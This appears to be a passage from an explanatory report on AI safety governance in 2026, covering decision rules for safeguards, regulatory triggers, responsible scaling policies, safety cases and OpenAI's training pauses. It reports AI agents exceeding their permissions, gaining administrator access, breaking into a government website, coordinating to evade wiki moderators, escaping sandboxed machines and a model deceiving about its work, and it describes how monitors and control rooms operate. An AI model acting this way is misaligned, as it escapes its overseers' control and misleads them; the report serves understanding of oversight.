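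Other warnings had less effect. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the first signs of that attack to well before July. OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems, and an internal model from the same family as Astra did the same in a separate test.

In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others how to get around this. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who uncovered the episode inferred that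 OpenAI's staff had noticed it and shut the agents down. If so, the staff acted on the warning, but the public heard about it only when the researchers published their findings in September. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

Before each successful warning, the company had decided which ability to look for, which tests would indicate it and what would follow from a high score. Nobody had made such preparations for an agent that breaks into a government website while looking up health spending, or for one that fills an abandoned wiki with messages. Those warnings came while the models were doing other work, and somebody had to find them among a vast number of harmless runs and realise what they meant.

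OpenAI also disclosed the two kinds of warning at different speeds. It announced its doubts about Astra's test results within a day, but took 29 days to tell the Australian government about a break-in that its security team had already written down.

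## When to put safety measures in place

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced that a model needed stronger safeguards, they usually weren't sure that it had become dangerous. A developer that waits to be sure will probably act too late, but safeguards cost money and slow down useful work. Developers therefore have to decide how likely the danger must be to justify adding safeguards.

### A rule for acting under uncertainty

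Suppose there is a real threshold, and that having safeguards a month too late costs nine times as much as having them a month too early. Call the chance that the system has already crossed the threshold *p*, and set the cost of a month too early at 1. Going without safeguards this month then has an expected cost of 9*p*. Having them has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because they are too early only if the system hasn't crossed. The two are equal when *p* is 10%. In general, safeguards should be ready when

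*p* = cost of being early ÷ (cost of being early + cost of being late)

The table applies this to a system that is below the threshold today and has a 2% chance of crossing it each month.

| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Chance at which safeguards should be ready | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 34 months |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 5 months |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 2 weeks |

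Safeguards also take time to build, so work has to start that much earlier. If they take a year and the ratio is nine, the developer should have started about seven months ago. A year-long project is already late at any ratio between five and twenty, because the safeguards should be ready in two to nine months.

Developers can measure some of the cost of adding safeguards early. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it was checking. The cost of adding them late is much harder to estimate, and others may bear most of it. Suppose early safeguards cost $50 million a month, and each month without them after the threshold carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $45 billion. The expected cost of a late month is then $450 million, nine times the cost of an early one. But if the company would have to pay only $5 billion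 of the damage, the two costs would be equal for the company, and it would wait until there was a 50% chance that the threshold had been passed. This gap between the company's costs and the total costs is a reason for governments to set some of the rules.

The rule is less useful for failures that nobody could repair. If being late could mean extinction, the ratio is so large that almost any probability justifies safeguards. It is then harder to tell whether the safeguards would work than whether they are justified. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that having a safeguard ready on time doesn't help if it fails on the first critical try.

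### Safeguards that grow with the danger

If danger rises gradually, there may be no threshold for *p* to refer to. A developer can instead keep adding safeguards as long as each one saves more than it costs. Suppose a system causes expected damage of $10 million a month, and each layer of safeguards costs $1 million a month and halves the remaining damage. The first three layers save $5 million, $2.5 million and $1.25 million a month. A fourth would save only about $0.6 million, so it isn't worth adding yet. If the expected damage doubled to $20 million a month, the fourth layer would save $1.25 million and be worth adding.

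Each doubling of the danger therefore justifies one more layer of safety measures, without anyone having to decide when the system became dangerous. The doubling might come from a more capable model or from giving the same model access to twice as many bank accounts. Access is often quicker to change than capability. An administrator can withdraw permission to move money in a minute, while a new monitoring system may take months.

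Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, takes roughly this approach to sabotage by AI systems. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer can give a fairly simple argument that its systems aren't capable of it. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should also draw on internal monitoring, limits on what models can access, and evidence about how they tend to behave.

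OpenAI now also adjusts its protections to how much a model can access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. During training, when OpenAI is less sure that a model is aligned, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Alignment and controls on the whole system matter more once people use the model for practical work and it has more access.

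When safeguards are added gradually, somebody can always put off the next small increase. Some safeguards also can't be added in small steps, since a company can't build half of an isolated computing cluster. So even if the danger doesn't begin on a particular date, people still need dates or events that make them stop and check.

### What can trigger a check

Together, two laws and Anthropic's policy use most of the possible triggers for safety measures. The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026.

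| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, SB 53 | Better tools, more access, improvements that need little training |
| Public release | SB 53 | Harm during training, testing and internal use |
| Internal use | SB 53, Anthropic | Changes that customers make later |
| Material change | SB 53 | Many small changes that add up |
| Fixed calendar | SB 53, Anthropic | Harm between two dates |
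| Continuous monitoring | OpenAI | Abilities a model hasn't used, and behaviour nobody thought to look for |

A compute threshold is a good signal to start building safeguards that take a long time, because a developer knows a model's training compute before the model exists. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and also counts later fine-tuning by the developer.

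Training compute is a poor guide to how capable a system becomes after training. An early version of OpenAI's policy, which the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises, called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Davidson and his colleagues found that tools and other additions often improved a system more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A customer could make such an improvement, equivalent to more than two doublings, without triggering a test. Developers have also come to depend less on big training runs. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so it built automated tests that can keep up.

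A check at release catches some faults in time, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it doesn't cover what the model did inside the company. SB 53 therefore also requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under both laws, applies to models it has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

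Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model, plus internal models that the company thinks pose significant extra risks. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. None of the work in Anthropic's automation index had reached full autonomy by August, so for now the company mostly uses its judgement to decide which internal models to cover.

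Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would rather have companies publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release anything. She considers a report that comes out with a product good enough only if something guarantees that the company isn't holding back a much stronger model. She doesn't expect scores alone to make anyone warn of danger, because models keep getting top scores on each test without clearly being a threat. She thinks the clearest signal would be researchers making discoveries faster than before, although it would come very late.

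Fixed testing schedules also have a problem, because the right interval between tests depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. According to the policy log that Anthropic (2026) maintains, the delay led to better tests, and the company extended the interval to six months so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. That was sensible at the time, but a model's abilities grow about 2.8-fold between six-monthly tests if they double every four months, and eightfold if they double every two. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and in May refined its rules for updates between them.

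The EU's code combines several triggers. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based on, for example, time, compute, stage of development or the access a model has. They also agree to update their reports if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. This is more flexible than a single numerical threshold, but it gives developers a lot of discretion, and they may choose points that cause them little trouble.

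Monitoring is the safety measure that comes closest to running continuously. OpenAI's system checks the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. It is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is serious and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a separate "Control Room" that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order.

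Noticing and deciding are therefore the slow part. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms over a billion agent runs. At half an hour each, they would take 500 hours of staff time, and tired staff may start dismissing real alerts. Monitoring also can't detect an ability that a model hasn't yet used, so developers can't rely on it to decide when to start a year-long project.

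### Changes that add up

SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a model. This covers a single large change, but five small changes could together transform a product without requiring a report, because none of them is substantial on its own. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have dealt with this problem for longer.

In the United States, a company normally needs new approval for a significant change to a medical device. This rule suits AI badly because developers want to keep improving it. In 2022 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself. In the plan, the company describes what it may change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. The company can then make those changes without applying again, but significant changes outside the plan need a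 new review. In its guidance, the agency also asks companies to consider how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

The owner of a composite system could do something similar. A plan for the coding assistant might allow small software updates after a standard test, but require a test of the whole product before anyone installs a new model or connects the assistant to another company's agent. The whole-product test would have caught the password leak in October if it had included the memory. Pre-approving changes would work less well for a general-purpose model because nobody can list in advance everything a better one might do, which is a good reason not to pre-approve model swaps.

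The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a changed system isn't checked as a whole. Boeing developed it from a design that regulators first certified in 1967, and US rules don't require parts unaffected by a change to meet all the newest standards. The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing gave the software more power over the aircraft and extended it to more flight conditions. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

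In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the documents Boeing submitted for certification had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended judging every change by its effects on the whole aircraft, including the crew. Aircraft makers missed this even with a full list of parts and decades of accident data. AI companies have neither, so they have more reason to test the whole product and should expect to miss more.

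### Why Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic's earlier policies promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it can't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

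This argument can greatly change the result of the decision rule. Suppose that competition triples the loss from acting early, from 1 to 3, because rivals overtake the company, and that the company's safeguards prevent only half of the damage, because rivals' models are just as dangerous. The benefit of being on time falls from 9 to 4.5, and the company should now wait until the chance of having crossed the danger threshold is 40% instead of 10%. If all the developers acted together, the figure would go back towards 10%. Anthropic accordingly keeps some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are taking the same measures.

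The argument is reasonable, but any company can use it, and each may overestimate how reckless the others are. It also applies more strongly to pauses than to less demanding measures. For example, a rival's behaviour gives Anthropic little reason to monitor its own agents less carefully.

The new policy also no longer specifies tests far in advance. It calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, and suggests that outside bodies judge it. Two weeks before the policy took effect, the company had explained why thresholds were becoming hard to use. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than the company liked. It therefore published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for any new frontier model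 clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Applying that trigger means comparing two models, which is much easier than deciding whether one of them has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals in place of the old promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these aren't hard commitments, though the company says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. When a model reaches the research-automation threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals and report on them, but not to stop. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

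### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI has moved its checks to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI says it is still working towards that standard and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

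The fullest news account of the guidelines is 卜's Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, a colleague writes a dissent identifying weaknesses in it, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company should also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

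That last requirement suits systems that keep changing, because an approval lasts only while the reasons for it still hold. The owner of a coding assistant could apply the same requirement. If the safety case relied on the assistant being unable to send data outside the company, connecting it to an outside agent would cancel the approval.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's November account adds reviews at those stages. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* says the proposal would be a big improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. It also argues that an attempt at misconduct should count as an incident even if something stopped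 it. This seems right, since failed attempts are the least harmful warnings a developer will get.

The people who approve these cases work for the company that wants to continue training. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people there for four months to study questions such as whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

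### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. Right after the Hugging Face attack in July, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. In August it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the delay to its largest run. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold then, waiting for engineers to move it to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research.

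In a second breach, in September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the breach to 2 September, but other accounts say 20 September, which fits an 11-day halt ending on 1 October. Singh also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

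By December, training had been running again for two months, now without live internet access. The company made a separate decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which had exceeded its authorised scope and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. In mid-November the company still listed the model among those it was holding back. The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

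These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while and start again. They happened partly because safety work started late. Training had to wait while engineers built isolation and monitoring that, by the decision rule, should have been ready before the models needed them. A company that does more of this work in advance can take shorter pauses.

Resuming didn't mean that OpenAI had found every weakness. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's own models, acting as attackers, had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities in tests is much better than finding them after an attack, but these findings suggest that the work has no natural end.

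OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind its competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news digest from 1 December, the company wants developers to agree on a series of capability limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first limit would be or what would count as passing the check, and its effect will depend on those details.

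### What can wait for better AI

Cotra's plan for crunch time depends on AI doing much of the protective work, which raises the question of how much people should do now. Waiting has advantages, because AI may soon do some jobs faster and more cheaply, and work designed for today's systems may not fit later ones. But how much time AI saves depends on the job.

Suppose two projects would each take people 24 months, and that AI will later make intellectual work ten times as fast. If one is entirely intellectual, such as finding flaws in software, it would then take 2.4 months and could wait. If half of the other is construction that AI can't speed up, that half would still take 12 months and the rest would take 1.2, so the project would miss a 12-month window even if it began on the first day.

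Cotra's main examples are of the second kind. She suggests building the physical infrastructure to stockpile protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time and which AI may not be especially good at when the danger arrives. She expects AI to do best at tasks where people can quickly check whether it has succeeded, such as coding. It may write a convincing plan long before it can manage the thousands of people needed to carry it out. Wiblin imagines an AI that designs a device to protect against new bioweapons and tells people to make ten billion copies, but can't help manufacture them. People who want to prepare could therefore specialise in the work that AI is likely to learn last.

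Cotra wants companies to disclose their worst internal incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. Work on these reporting rules also needs to start early, because companies will resist embarrassing disclosures and agreement could take years. She prefers public reports to private ones sent to a government office, which may have too few experts to interpret the evidence quickly and too little influence to make others listen. Raising the alarm would probably require a society-wide debate, as it did with COVID, and rumours in San Francisco won't persuade officials in Washington or Brussels to take costly action. She notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both concentrate on transparency and protect whistleblowers.

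Some preparations would be useful even if AI progress stalled. A stockpile of masks and vaccines would help in an ordinary pandemic, which reduces the cost of having one too early. If its other uses offset half of that cost, then with the original ratio of nine, the stockpile should be ready when the chance of having crossed the threshold reaches about 5%, instead of 10%.
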